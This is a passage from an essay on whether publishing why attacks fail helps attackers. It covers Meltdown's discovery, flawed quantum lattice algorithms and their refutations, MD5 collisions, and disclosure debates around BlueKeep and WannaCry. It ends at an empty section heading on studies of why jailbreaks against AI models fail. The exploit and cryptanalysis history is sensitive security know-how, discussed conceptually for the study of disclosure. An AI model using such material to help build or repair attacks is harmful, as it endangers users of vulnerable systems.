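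The researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria, by contrast, knew the idea long before the post. Fogh had discussed it with Daniel Gruss in August 2016 and with Michael Schwarz that November, and he proposed it to the group as a project in March 2017. Everyone was busy, and Fogh himself was sceptical. Gruss thought chipmakers would have caught such an obvious hole in testing. According to the Taipei Times, these doubts grew when Fogh then tried the attack and failed.

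The Graz team changed its mind because large companies took an interest in a patch it had written for the Linux operating system. The patch, called KAISER, hides nearly all of the kernel's memory from ordinary programs. The team wrote it to fix a smaller weakness that let programs learn where the kernel kept its data, but not what the data was. In the autumn, engineers at Google, Amazon and Microsoft began working hard to get KAISER into Linux, and they did not always explain why. Amazon found that one patch made certain operations take about 400% longer, and still argued that every Linux user should have it.

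Gruss could not see why anyone would accept that slowdown to fix the original problem. Schwarz concluded that somebody had found a much bigger attack. On 3 December they ran tests similar to Fogh's, and the tests worked. The team told Intel the next day, and on 13 December Intel replied that others had already reported the flaw.

The Graz team had lacked a reason to think the attack would succeed. Fogh had given them the idea a year earlier, but his negative result made it look less promising. The patch activity then suggested that somebody had made it work, and that was more useful to the team than Fogh's careful account of why he had failed.

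The patch may have influenced Cyberus as well. Fogh's post explains how Prescher knew what to try, but it may not explain why he tried it that week. If each team had been equally likely to succeed on any of the 159 days between the post and the public announcement on 3 January, the chance of both succeeding within ten days of each other would have been only about one in eight. That is weak evidence of a common cause, but the patch activity is an obvious candidate. The Taipei Times also reports that in late November the Cyberus team became convinced that Intel was telling its big customers more than it told Linux developers, but does not make clear whether this was before or after Prescher's experiment.

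### What would have happened without the post

Intel already knew about Meltdown when Fogh published his post, because Project Zero had reported it. Jann Horn's first report to Intel and two other chip companies, on 1 June, covered only Spectre, according to a note by Horn, although the Taipei Times gives the impression that it covered both flaws. Project Zero had discussed whether a program could read kernel memory directly and thought it unlikely, but later tested the idea and found that it worked. Fogh confirms that Horn had no access to his work before the post appeared.

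The post therefore cannot have caused the first discovery. A group that included the cryptographer Paul Kocher also found Spectre independently, and Intel told the Graz researchers that they were the fourth team to report this kind of attack. Gruber (2018) quotes a Wired article in which Kocher calls it "a crazy coincidence".

Fogh thinks this was less of a coincidence than it looked, because years of published research had led up to the discovery. From about 2005, researchers showed how to learn secrets by timing the cache. In 2013 a team showed that a processor does much of the work of a forbidden read before refusing it, which reveals the kernel's layout. By the end of 2016 others had shown that the processor's guesses about which instructions come next also leak information. Fogh compares researchers to explorers filling in a map, who all see the same blank spot. He and Gruss had become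 friends through a series of such overlaps in their work, and eventually began working together partly to stop competing.

Other researchers' accounts support him. Binghamton University points out that both Horn and Fogh drew on work by its researchers. Daniel Genkin, who helped find Spectre, told Knowledge at Wharton that in 2016 it was "just an idea floating around". Two teams also independently discovered Foreshadow, a related processor flaw, and the first told Intel on the day Meltdown became public, according to foreshadowattack.eu.

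Hackaday (2018) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the summer of 2017, arguing that Meltdown can't have been obvious because some very clever people came close to it and still missed it. A paper from the early 1990s had warned about the general danger, and it took more than twenty years for anyone to turn the warning into an attack. But a flaw that has been hard to find for twenty years can become much easier to find once researchers have solved the neighbouring problems. By 2017 the remaining obstacle was largely disbelief. Horn's team thought the attack unlikely, the Graz team thought Intel would have noticed, and Prescher at first thought his own result could not be true.

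The four reports were not independent discoveries, however. Horn's reports to Intel set off the patch activity that persuaded the Graz team to try. Prescher started from Fogh's post. Only Horn and Kocher's group seem to have made their discoveries without a strong hint from someone else's work on the attack, and both had read the same published literature.

If Fogh had published nothing, Horn would still have found Meltdown, and the Graz team would still have had Fogh's idea and the patch. Cyberus would probably not have found it when it did. Withholding the post would have done very little to stop skilled researchers. It might have done more to stop criminals who had not followed ten years of processor research, since the post gave them a short summary of where that research was heading.

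If Fogh is right that published research made the flaw ripe for discovery, then the publications together helped attackers, even if each made little difference alone. But the same research also led to KAISER, a patch the Graz team published to deal with a lesser weakness. Lipp and colleagues found that it also blocked nearly all of Meltdown, and Microsoft and Apple based their own fixes on the same idea. If researchers had kept quiet about the earlier leaks, defenders might have had no such patch ready.

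Intel already knew about Meltdown from Project Zero when it received the reports that followed the post. It was at first reluctant to let the Graz and Cyberus researchers take part in the response, and put them in touch with the others only after they pressed. The post could easily have mattered more, because if Project Zero had not gone back to an idea it first thought unlikely, Intel might have first learned of Meltdown from Prescher.

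### The patch gave the secret away

Intel and its partners followed coordinated disclosure and planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, once the fixes were ready. Keeping the flaws secret until then was difficult because Linux developers work in public. Intel's partners could say they were fixing the smaller weakness that KAISER was designed to address, but they were working much too hard for that explanation to be convincing.

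On 20 December, Corbet (2017) wrote in *The current state of kernel page-table isolation* that developers were rushing through a deep change that slowed computers by an estimated 5%, which they would normally argue about for years. He thought it had "all the markings of a security patch" with a deadline. According to an Ars Technica article quoted on TechPowerUp, an AMD developer's contribution to Linux came "very close" to revealing the flaw just after Christmas.

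On New Year's Day a blogger with no special interest in security went further. In *The mysterious case of the Linux Page Table Isolation patches* (2018), python sweetness noted that somebody had removed comments from the code, that documentation was missing, and that Intel, Amazon and Google employees were copied in on the emails. The blogger correctly inferred a secret hardware flaw, but wrongly guessed that it was a new form of Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts data in memory chips.

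The news site The Register reported the Intel flaw on 2 January in *Kernel-memory-leaking Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018). The next day it updated the story to say that a doctoral student in Amsterdam had built a working demonstration. The student had tagged the announcement with the name of the Linux patch. Intel and the others disclosed the flaws that same day, before all the fixes were ready.

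The Graz team found the right flaw using the patch and Fogh's idea, whereas the blogger, who also had the patch, guessed the wrong one. Someone who publishes a diagnosis can judge what it reveals at the time, but cannot know what clue will appear four months later and make it more useful.

Schneier on Security's *The Effects of the Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* observes that fixing a processor flaw takes many companies, which makes the flaw much harder to keep secret. Even so, the secret came out only about a week early, which Simon Willison's Weblog (2018) calls "pretty amazing". The secrecy lasted seven months, long enough for developers of the main operating systems to prepare fixes, though several attentive people saw through it near the end.

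### Readers who never came forward

Everyone known to have completed the attack before the last few days of secrecy reported it privately to Intel. This is encouraging, but the sample is biased, since these researchers are known because they reported it. Someone who read Fogh's post in August, got the attack working and used it to steal passwords would have had good reason to keep quiet. The attack consists of memory reads by an ordinary program, so it would also have left little evidence.

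If half of the teams able to complete the attack from the post would report it, then we would expect about two teams to have completed it without reporting it, since two teams that knew Fogh's idea did report it. If nine in ten would report it, there were probably no unreported cases. Nobody knows the real proportion, and two teams are far too few to estimate it.

Official denials are weak evidence. According to Digital Trends, a White House cybersecurity official said the US National Security Agency had not known about the flaws, but the agency would have had reason to deny it either way. Even proof that someone had used Meltdown in the autumn of 2017 would not show that the post was responsible. Intel had by then told a number of companies about the flaws, including Lenovo and Alibaba in China, and any of them could have leaked them.

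Fogh kept researching after the post and got some positive results, which he planned to turn into an academic paper. After the announcement in January, he decided not to publish the rest.

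## Cryptanalysis: errors in claimed attacks and the attempts to correct them

Fogh kept his later results to himself, but cryptanalysts publish most of what they find, including attacks that might endanger widely used encryption. When an attack turns out to be wrong, they publish the error too.

Nobody can prove that an everyday cipher is secure. Shannon's proof applies only to ciphers whose key is as long as the message, which is too cumbersome for a web browser. Other ciphers rely on a mathematical problem being hard, and much of the evidence that it is hard comes from capable people trying and failing to solve it. Failed attempts add to this evidence only if others hear about them. Designers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle can make a cipher public, but it earns trust only after people have attacked it.

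Publishing attacks also helps eliminate weak ciphers. In 2016 the US standards agency NIST began a public process to choose encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Fernandez (2026) recounts in *Beyond LWE* that attacks using only ordinary computers broke two candidates in 2022. One was Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, whose smallest version took about 53 hours to break on a laptop.

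False alarms also do damage. Ivezic (2026), in *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*, warned organisations not to let an unverified attack stop them from installing new encryption, since their old encryption has a weakness that everyone already acknowledges. Ending such an alarm takes an explanation that outsiders can check, because the companies and governments that chose a cipher have an interest in saying that an attack on it fails.

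### What a lattice attack would break

A lattice is a regular grid of points in n dimensions. It can be described by n arrows, or vectors, from the origin, because every point is a sum of whole-number multiples of them. The shortest vector problem is to find the point nearest to the origin, other than the origin itself. This is easy in two dimensions, but in several hundred, starting from long vectors that point in nearly the same direction, nobody knows an efficient way to find even a roughly approximate answer. In the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026), the lattice cryptographer Peikert explains that encryption can rest on the difficulty of finding a vector within a factor such as n or n² of the shortest. The best efficient algorithms only achieve factors close to 2ⁿ. For n = 500, n² is 250,000 and 2ⁿ has 151 digits.

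Much lattice-based encryption uses a related problem, learning with errors, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Someone picks secret whole numbers and publishes many approximate equations about them. With secrets a and b and arithmetic that wraps around at 17, one equation might be 4a + 9b ≈ 6, where the true value could be 5, 6 or 7. Anyone could solve exact equations by elimination, as in school algebra. But elimination adds multiples of equations together, which makes the errors grow until they hide the answer. Regev proved that a method for solving random cases of this problem would also let a quantum computer solve approximate versions of hard problems on every lattice.

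In August 2024 NIST published two standards that rest on a structured form of learning with errors, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. They are meant to replace older systems such as RSA, which a large quantum computer could break using an algorithm that Peter Shor found in 1994. A fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems could break the replacements too. According to *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024), people thought such an algorithm unlikely partly because the quantum techniques with very large speed advantages do not seem to help with general lattices. This argument also rests on failed attempts.

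### The error in Chen's ninth step

In the same paper, posted on 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University in Beijing claimed to have found such an algorithm. The algorithm centred on a nine-step quantum procedure, and each run was supposed to produce one exact equation about the secret numbers and the errors. A number of runs roughly proportional to n would give enough equations to solve by elimination.

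Chen pointed out that the algorithm did not break Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM. Kyber's arithmetic wraps around at 3,329. Chen's algorithm needed that number to grow roughly as the square of the dimension, which for 768 dimensions is about 590,000 before any constant factors. Peikert thought such limits hardly mattered, because if the basic approach had worked, other researchers would probably have improved it.

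On 18 April Chen reported an error in Step 9, which Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had found independently of each other. He said he did not know how to fix it and withdrew the claim.

Chen publicly identified which of the nine steps had failed. Unlike the mistakes in ransomware, this error was easier to find than to fix. Wu and Vidick both found it within eight days, but more than two and a half years later nobody has published a fix that other experts accept. If either of them had kept quiet, it would also have made little difference, because the other had found the same error.

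The notice gave potential attackers information they could not have learned from experience. A ransomware gang eventually sees that victims are recovering their files, but no existing quantum computer is large enough to run Chen's algorithm and show that it fails. A government planning to use it on a future machine might have believed in it for years. Keeping quiet about the error in Step 9 could have wasted that government's time, but banks and ministries everywhere would also have gone on believing in the attack.

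In September 2025, Yifan Zhang's *Exact Coset Sampling for Quantum Lattice Algorithms* proposed a repair that replaces Steps 8 and 9 of Chen's algorithm with a single new procedure. The paper names Chen's algorithm as its starting point, so publication prompted the attempt.

Daniel Apon, a cryptographer at the defence company Anduril, answered in October 2025 with *So about that Quantum Lattice Thing*. He objected that Zhang's first version required knowing the answer in advance to compute it, and that Zhang misunderstood basic quantum mechanics in a later version. Zhang kept revising, and a chronology in the forum thread *A new paper by Daniel Simon might indicate lattice based crypto* lists eight versions up to May 2026, including one that appeared eight days after Apon's first rebuttal. The chronology's compiler thinks that this version probably responds to Apon, though it does not mention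 him.

The current version claims much less. It applies to learning with errors only if several conditions hold. One is that the process that prepares the quantum state also supplies information about an offset that changes with every run. This information is not the answer itself, but the attacker would again have to get it from somewhere. Nobody seems to have confirmed or refuted this version, since Apon's rebuttal covers only earlier ones. Fernandez concludes that even a correct version would not apply to the parameters of any system in use.

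Some debunkings leave nothing to repair. In 2021 Lior Eldar and Sean Hallgren described a fast quantum algorithm for a problem on certain lattices. Léo Ducas and Wessel van Woerden then observed that well-known algorithms for ordinary computers already solved the same cases. To threaten encryption, an attacker would have to apply the idea to a different, harder problem, and their observation did not identify one.

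### Simon's algorithm

The next alarm was more serious, partly because it came from Daniel Simon, whose 1994 algorithm had inspired Shor's. On 6 August 2026 Simon, who now works at Amazon Web Services, released a draft, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026), in which he claimed a fast solution to that problem. He said the method would also solve learning with errors and find short vectors in lattices, because Regev and others had shown how to turn those problems into the dihedral coset problem.

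In the dihedral coset problem, a solver receives quantum samples that all encode the same secret number d, smaller than N = 2ⁿ. Guo and Yang (2026), in *Rigorous Statements and Proofs of the Lemmas in Simon's Algorithm*, note that a modest number of samples determines d, so the only difficulty is extracting it quickly.

A standard first step turns each sample into an ordinary random number y, called the label, and one quantum bit that encodes the secret d as an angle of dy/N of a full turn. If the label is N/2, the angle is zero when d is even and half a turn when d is odd, and a measurement can tell the two apart. But a random label equals N/2 with probability only 1/N, so the solver has to combine samples whose labels add up to N/2.

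Greg Kuperberg's 2005 method combines samples in pairs, and the number of samples it needs grows faster than any fixed power of n. Regev proposed combining many at once. His method puts every possible selection of the samples into one quantum state and adds up the labels in each selection. It then measures every bit of the total except the leading one, which records whether the total includes an extra N/2. The remaining selections fall into two groups, and the last bit of d determines whether the groups have the same sign or opposite signs.

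The method must erase the record of which samples each selection contains before it can read that sign, because the two groups cannot interfere while the record exists. Regev needed a fast algorithm to erase it, one that finds which labels in a long list add up to a given total, and nobody has one. Simon claimed to erase it without solving that problem.

### Eleven days of public checking

Simon's draft rested on four lemmas, or intermediate results, and proved only one in full. Specialists began checking the others in an open online chat, and Simon joined in. Elena Kirshanova, a co-author of earlier work that Simon relied on, shared her analysis in a public document.

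Apon focused on the third lemma. Simon's algorithm sorts the samples into groups, measures them, and keeps only the groups whose measurements are all zeros. The proof treated the measurements as if they had played no part in choosing the groups. This is like keeping only the coins that landed heads and then calculating as though they could still have landed either way.

According to Ivezic's day-by-day account, Apon published a paper on 9 August describing a theorem that the proof needed but lacked. On 10 August he said he believed the lemma was false and that he could not repair the analysis. Simon posted a revised draft the next day, and Apon answered that night with a one-page counterexample. By 17 August Simon had revised the draft four times. He responded about as fast as the DarkSide gang had. The gang could correct its program directly, but Simon needed an argument his critics would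 accept.

An algorithm can work even if its proof is flawed, and many methods work before anyone can prove that they do. According to Ivezic, on 9 August none of the experts was calling the algorithm itself wrong. In an interview recorded four days later, Peikert said that finding the proof flawed was "an insufficient conclusion".

Experiments could not settle the matter either, because Simon's algorithm used more than n¹³ samples for each bit of the secret, which is over 8,000 even for n = 2. In *Relaxing constraints in Simon's algorithm*, Bernstein (2026) remarked that a very slow algorithm can be hard to tell from one that does not work at all. He noticed that Simon's stated reasons for expecting success seemed to apply equally to versions that used far fewer samples, the fewest being around n¹·⁵ log n. For n = 1,000, that is a few hundred thousand instead of more than 10³⁹, ignoring constant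 factors. He offered no evidence that any version worked, but wanted one small enough to simulate so that people could test the idea.

If the algorithm had been sound, Bernstein would have published an enormous improvement to an attack on much of the world's new encryption. He may well have been right to publish. Defenders have time to react to an attack that needs a machine nobody has built, and they would have learned sooner from a more efficient version whether they needed to.

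Guo and Yang went furthest in repairing the proof. Their paper, which the archive received on 17 August, gave complete proofs of the three lemmas that Simon had only sketched, one of them in a weaker form that was still enough for the rest of the argument. Their argument depends on one assumption, that the choice of groups does not depend on the measurements. Simon's algorithm violates this assumption in the same place that Apon had attacked, so Guo and Yang's work reduced the various objections to one missing condition.

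### A proof that the algorithm cannot work

By then, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) had proved that Simon's algorithm could not find the last bit of the secret efficiently, however anyone analysed it. Their proof appeared on 15 August in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP*. Ragavan had earlier advised Simon on part of the draft, and the three thank Simon in the longer version of their paper for discussions. The people attacking the cipher and those checking the attack belonged to the same small community and wanted the same question answered.

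They argue that after the algorithm measures the total, it uses the labels only to compute the leading bits of the sums of small groups. The later bits of a label almost never affect these leading bits, so the algorithm would behave in nearly the same way if it kept only the first third of each label.

The lost bits are essential. Two selections can interfere only if their totals agree in every measured bit, and that depends on the labels down to their last digits. Without those digits, the interference averages out over all their possible values, and almost no information about the secret remains.

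Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026), in *A Fourier-Label Information-Loss Barrier for Dihedral Coset Algorithms*, turn this into a general theorem. Suppose an algorithm follows Regev's first steps with m samples, and then reduces each label to one of K possible values by a rule fixed in advance. Its advantage, meaning how far its output can depend on the last bit of the secret, is then at most

m√(K/N).

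For Simon's algorithm, K is about 2^(n/3), so the square root is about 2^(−n/3). At n = 1,000, the algorithm would use roughly 10⁴⁰ samples and 2^(−n/3) is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so its advantage is around 10⁻⁶⁰, and no cleverer use of the same information can improve on that. Simon could have answered Apon with a better proof for the same algorithm, but he has to change the algorithm to get around this theorem.

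"Cannot work" here means "cannot work in a reasonable time". Each run of the algorithm adds a little advantage, so under the theorem the answer is nearly useless unless the algorithm is run exponentially many times. In a post on the day the proof appeared, Bernstein (2026) put the running time at no less than 2^(n/9), and noted that a known way of carrying out Regev's approach takes around 2^(2n/9). The bound alone therefore does not show that Simon's algorithm is slower than that older method, but both would take exponential time.

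The three also released a version of their proof for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Lean confirmed the theorem for a formal model of the algorithm, but people still have to judge whether the model matches Simon's draft. The three had proved a narrower result themselves before finding the general one in conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which also helped write the Lean version. Their first paper appeared on the archive nine days after Simon's draft became public.

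The theorem also implies that a fast method of this kind must use nearly all of every label. If an algorithm drops t bits from each label, K/N is 2^(−t) and the limit on its advantage becomes m/2^(t/2). With a million samples (m ≈ 2²⁰), dropping 60 bits caps the advantage at about one in a thousand. Dropping 20 bits gives a limit far above 1, which rules out nothing. Gupte and colleagues state this requirement explicitly and hope that it will "help guide future efforts" to solve the problem.

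This is the clearest case so far of a debunking that deliberately gives attackers advice, but the advice helps them little. It rules out a shortcut without explaining how to erase the selections quickly, which was always the hard part. Regev's version already used the whole of each label but relied on a solver that nobody has, so a reader who follows the advice is back where the field was before Simon's draft. The paper also lists some changes that the theorem, as worded, does not cover, such as keeping the labels in memory without using them, and explains why they would not help. It identifies no genuine repair, though it does not claim that none exists.

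### Simon's reply

Simon has not withdrawn the claim. In October he revised the draft again and added a reply to the proof. The algorithm keeps only groups whose measurements were all zeros. According to Fernandez's summary, Simon's main argument is that the refutation gives the wrong prediction because it averages over information that this selection depends on. He concedes that his fourth lemma would fail if that information were discarded.

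Fernandez finds that the theorem still applies despite the reply, because it covers anything an algorithm might do with the information it has kept, including discarding unsuccessful runs and starting again. Keeping only the successful runs can multiply a small advantage, but by no more than about the inverse of the probability of success. The step in question succeeds with probability of about 2/n, so at n = 1,000 the advantage could grow about 500 times, from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 5 × 10⁻⁵⁸, which is still negligible. This judgement is Fernandez's own, but the arithmetic is easy to follow, and anyone rebutting it would have to show where it goes wrong.

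Nobody seems to have published a working version since. This is some evidence that there is no easy repair, because researchers now improve published results very fast when they can. On 1 August OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that a certain lattice problem stays hard even if the solver may miss the best answer by a factor of n^(1/400). Peikert describes how people used AI models to raise the exponent to almost 1/2 within days. Simon's draft received a lot of expert attention in the same month, and the published diagnoses showed exactly where it failed.

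The refutation gave defenders a quick, checkable reason to keep installing ML-KEM, but it ruled out only one method and did not prove that the dihedral coset problem is hard. The episode also prompted Fernandez to work out which systems a real solution would endanger. Ivezic concluded that protection against a lattice attack has to come from another branch of mathematics. Many organisations combine lattice encryption with an older method as a backup, but a quantum computer able to run Simon's algorithm could also run Shor's and break the older one.

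### Mistakes that led to better attacks

Some older attacks did improve after people explained what was wrong with them. In August 2004, Xiaoyun Wang, Dengguo Feng, Xuejia Lai and Hongbo Yu announced collisions for MD5, a widely used function that reduces any file to a 128-bit fingerprint. A collision is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint. Other researchers ran MD5 on the published pair and got two different fingerprints. The four had read the bytes of MD5's standard starting values in the wrong order, so they began the calculation from the wrong values.

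The diagnosis that the team had used the wrong starting values made it clear what to fix, and they published correct collisions within days. Their method did not depend on particular starting values, so they only had to run it again. The diagnosis probably saved them very little time, because they were about to present the work at the year's main cryptography conference, where somebody would have tried the example and found the error.

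The first announcement gave the colliding files but not the method used to find them. Philip Hawkes, Michael Paddon and Gregory Rose worked out a good deal of the method from the files alone, before the team described it in 2005. Capable readers can similarly work out much of how a ransomware decryptor works from the tool itself.

Defenders gained years of warning, but not all of them used it. In 2008 researchers used an MD5 collision to forge a certificate that web browsers would have trusted, to show the danger was real. In 2012 investigators found that the spyware Flame had used another MD5 collision to pass as a Microsoft update. If the critics of 2004 had kept the byte-order mistake to themselves and it had somehow gone uncorrected, people who relied on MD5 would have had one more reason to dismiss the attack.

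The boomerang attack improved much more slowly. David Wagner introduced it in 1999 to attack a cipher in two halves. The attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a chosen way, alters both results, decrypts them, and checks whether the original difference comes back. If the pattern for the first half holds with probability p and the pattern for the second with probability q, the usual estimate of the probability of success is p²q², or 1 in 65,536 when p and q are both 1/16.

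The estimate of a boomerang attack's chance of success assumes that the two halves of the cipher behave independently. In 2011 Sean Murphy gave realistic examples in which they do not. In some, the patterns used for the two halves were incompatible, so the attack could not work. He warned cryptographers to treat such published estimates with great caution.

In 2018 Carlos Cid, Tao Huang, Thomas Peyrin, Yu Sasaki and Ling Song published the boomerang connectivity table, which shows how the two halves fit together where they meet. It identifies the incompatible patterns that Murphy had found, and also patterns that fit together better than the old estimate implied. They used it to improve the known attacks on weakened versions of the cipher Deoxys-BC. They cited Murphy's finding, so his diagnosis contributed to the stronger attack.

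It is harder to say how much Murphy's paper contributed to the table. By 2010 other researchers had found cases in which the connection between the halves helped the attacker, and the table brought these together with the cases Murphy had found. Somebody might well have built it without him. Defenders benefited directly, because a designer can calculate the table for a new cipher and choose components that help a boomerang attacker less.

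The negative result that did the most damage to a cipher in 2026 came from a failed construction. Peikert recounts that a group of researchers was trying to build a system for looking up records in a database without revealing which ones. They found an obstacle that made their technique impossible, then realised that it gave them an attack on Classic McEliece, an encryption scheme with roots in the 1970s. The attack still requires far too much computation to carry out, but it is much faster than any earlier one. The researchers published it and said their ideas should extend to recovering secret keys. Fernandez reports that Germany's information security agency now advises against new deployments of the scheme.

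## Software exploits: disclosure, crashes and kill switches

Replacing an encryption scheme takes years, but a software company can often fix a flaw in its program within weeks. Most arguments about publishing software flaws concern what outsiders should learn during those weeks and in the months afterwards, when many users still haven't installed the fix.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what its owner never intended, such as run their own code on another person's server. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the vulnerability, and a patch fixes the mistake. A proof of concept is an exploit written to show that a vulnerability is real. It may work only in a laboratory, and making it work on strangers' computers can take far longer than writing it.

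A patch can reveal the flaw it corrects, as happened with Meltdown. Anyone who compares the program before and after the patch can see where the mistake was, and an exploit for it keeps working on every computer without the patch.

### Full disclosure, coordinated disclosure and silence

In 2002 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Labs, published a paper showing that someone with the key to one office could make a master key for the whole building. Newspapers covered it in January 2003, and locksmiths sent Blaze angry emails. According to *To Tell or Not to Tell* (Fisher, 2003), locksmiths and criminals had known the method for decades. Blaze replied that the trade had kept the method quiet for over a century without warning its customers.

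The case for full disclosure is about as strong here as it gets, since the secret was mainly being kept from the people at risk. Schneier told Fisher that full disclosure is "the worst we can do, except for everything else", because when people keep flaws quiet, nothing improves. But the locksmiths had a better point than their emails suggest. The method took almost no skill, so the paper could help a dishonest tenant who would never have learned it from a burglar. Locks also can't be patched like software, so the owner of a large building has to pay for new ones, and many won't.

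Publishing working code is riskier than publishing a description. The British researcher David Litchfield included sample code with his warning about a flaw in Microsoft's database software. The Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in January 2003, was based on that code. Litchfield wondered publicly whether releasing exploits did more harm than good, but hundreds of people wrote to encourage him and he decided to continue. He argued that attackers already share exploits among themselves, and that defenders who never see one will always lag behind.

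Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 makes a similar argument in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. He says that well-funded attackers will write their own exploits anyway, that defenders need the code to test whether their protections work, and that AI can now turn it into detection rules within seconds. Rapid7 publishes exploits as part of its business, so McKee has an interest in the answer. His opening example also counts against him, because when someone released a proof of concept for React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, in December 2025, attackers used it against more than 50 organisations within hours.

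Under coordinated disclosure, Google's Project Zero normally gives the software's maker 90 days to write a patch, so that the maker can't delay forever. The best argument for coordinated disclosure is that most attackers could not have found the flaw themselves, so users who install patches promptly can protect themselves before those attackers know about it. It does much less for users who patch late. The Slammer worm used a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier.

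Augustus Uht, a computer architect at the University of Rhode Island, argues in Computer Architecture Today that researchers should say nothing about a vulnerability until somebody uses it in an attack. His main example is Spectre, the flaw announced alongside Meltdown. He says that no protection was effective without a severe loss of speed until the summer after the announcement, and then only for some processors. He adds that merely knowing an attack is possible is enough to make other people look for it.

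Uht also answers the complaint that companies ignore flaws until publicity forces them to act. Uht argues that a company with limited staff should fix the most dangerous flaws first, and that those are the ones everybody has heard about. This fairly describes how companies behave, but it assumes that attackers learn about flaws mainly from disclosure, and Blaze's locksmiths are a counterexample. Waiting for an attack in the wild also works only if somebody notices it, and an attack like Spectre leaves very little trace.

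How much reporting a flaw hurts criminals depends largely on how many serious flaws there are. Uht thinks the supply is effectively infinite. If so, a researcher and a criminal will rarely find the same flaw, and reporting one takes almost nothing away from criminals. If serious flaws are scarce, fixing one often deprives criminals of a flaw they have or soon would have. Several teams found the processor flaws within a few months of each other, which suggests that at least the most valuable flaws are scarcer than Uht thinks.

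### BlueKeep

Unlike the exploits in these arguments, which worked, the public exploit for BlueKeep often failed. BlueKeep is a flaw in the part of Windows used to control a computer remotely, and Microsoft patched it in May 2019. Sean Dillon, a researcher at the company RiskSense, wrote a proof of concept and gave it to Metasploit, a free collection of exploits that Rapid7 maintains for security testing. When Rapid7 released it on 6 September, the company said in *Initial Metasploit Exploit Module for BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) that it expected to make the exploit more reliable over time.

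In Trend Micro's *Metasploit Publishes Working BlueKeep Exploit*, Brent Cook, who managed Metasploit's engineering, said the release particularly helped defenders who rely on free tools to test their systems and decide what to fix first. Trend Micro pointed out that attackers could use the same information to improve their own tools.

Around the beginning of November, the researcher Kevin Beaumont noticed that 10 of the 11 decoy computers he had set up to attract attackers had crashed. Someone was using an exploit based on the Metasploit one to try to install software that mines cryptocurrency. According to a news report copied on Geeks.fyi (2019), the crashes led researchers to discover the attacks.

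Dillon concluded that the likely cause of the crashes was Microsoft's patch for Meltdown, which his own test computer lacked. He told reporters this and proposed a fix. *BlueKeep exploit to get a fix for its BSOD problem* (2019) reported that Metasploit would adopt the fix that week, which would make BlueKeep attacks more reliable.

Dillon publicly diagnosed and repaired the failure in his published exploit, knowing that criminals were using a copy. The criminals probably knew that something was wrong, since most of their targets never responded. They may not have known why, because the cause lay in the victims' computers rather than in their own code. People who copy an exploit are also the most likely to need its author's help. On the face of it, this was a worse choice than publishing a fault in ransomware, since Dillon and Metasploit supplied the repair as well as the diagnosis.

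Honest testers needed the correction too, because companies that hire people to test their networks don't want their servers crashed, and Microsoft's patch had been available for almost six months. But Toulas mentions hundreds of thousands of vulnerable systems in *BlueKeep Exploit Gets More Reliable with BSOD Problem Fix*, and the repair risked removing the crashes that had exposed the attackers. Metasploit could have waited a few months without much inconvenience to testers, who had managed with the unreliable version since September.

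Nobody seems to have traced a later attack to the corrected exploit, and the widely feared BlueKeep worm never appeared. This suggests the harm was small, but a reliable exploit crashes fewer computers, so researchers have fewer signs of an attack to find.

### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware that spread from computer to computer without anyone's help, using an exploit stolen from the US National Security Agency. It began spreading on 12 May 2017 and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months earlier.

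Before it did any damage, the program tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, and it shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, registered the address that afternoon to monitor the infections, and found that this had stopped most of the attack. Journalists called the address a kill switch. The next day, Hutchins published an account of what he had done.

Altered versions of WannaCry appeared by 14 May. One contacted a different address, which the researcher Matthieu Suiche quickly registered too. Another skipped the kill-switch check, but the part that locks files was damaged, so it spread without locking anything. The changes looked like edits to the finished program, so whoever made them probably did not have the source code and was probably not WannaCry's author.

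The version without a kill switch kept spreading for years. In 2019 Sophos examined more than 2,700 variants and found that all of them bypassed the kill switch and none could lock files. They gave some protection, because WannaCry did not reinfect a computer that already had a copy. But in August 2018 a variant stopped machines in several factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which first estimated the cost at about 3% of a quarter's revenue. The missing kill switch may not have mattered there, since factory machines without an internet connection could not have reached the kill switch's address.

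The kill switch could hardly have stayed secret. Anyone who studied the program could see the address, and the attackers could see their infections stopping. Defenders also urgently needed to know about it. Some network administrators were blocking the address because it looked dangerous, which allowed the ransomware to run.

It is much easier to work out what attackers could do with an explanation than to predict what they will do, as WannaCry illustrates. In a narrow sense, publicity about its kill switch led to repairs within two days. But although the repair was trivial and the kill switch was widely known, nobody is known to have released a version that spread widely without a kill switch and also locked files. WannaCry's own authors never did so, and they have not said why.

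### Counting what follows disclosure

Single cases like these can't show what disclosure usually does. Ahmed, Lee and Deokar's *Does Public Disclosure of Vulnerabilities Affect Hacker Participation in Bug Bounty Programs?*, presented at the Black Hat conference in 2023, uses records from a website where companies pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The records cover 83,473 reports that 368 companies dealt with over 80 months. The companies published 8,712 of them, or 10.4%.

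For each company and month, Ahmed and his colleagues compared the number of vulnerabilities resolved with the share of earlier reports that the company had made public. They allowed for lasting differences between companies and for changes that affected the whole website. When a company had published a larger share of its reports, outsiders later found fewer vulnerabilities, and fewer outsiders succeeded. Experienced hackers accounted for the decline, as beginners showed no change. Ahmed and his colleagues think that examples of old bugs lead people to focus on similar ones and miss others.

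## Jailbreaks: studies of why attacks on AI models fail

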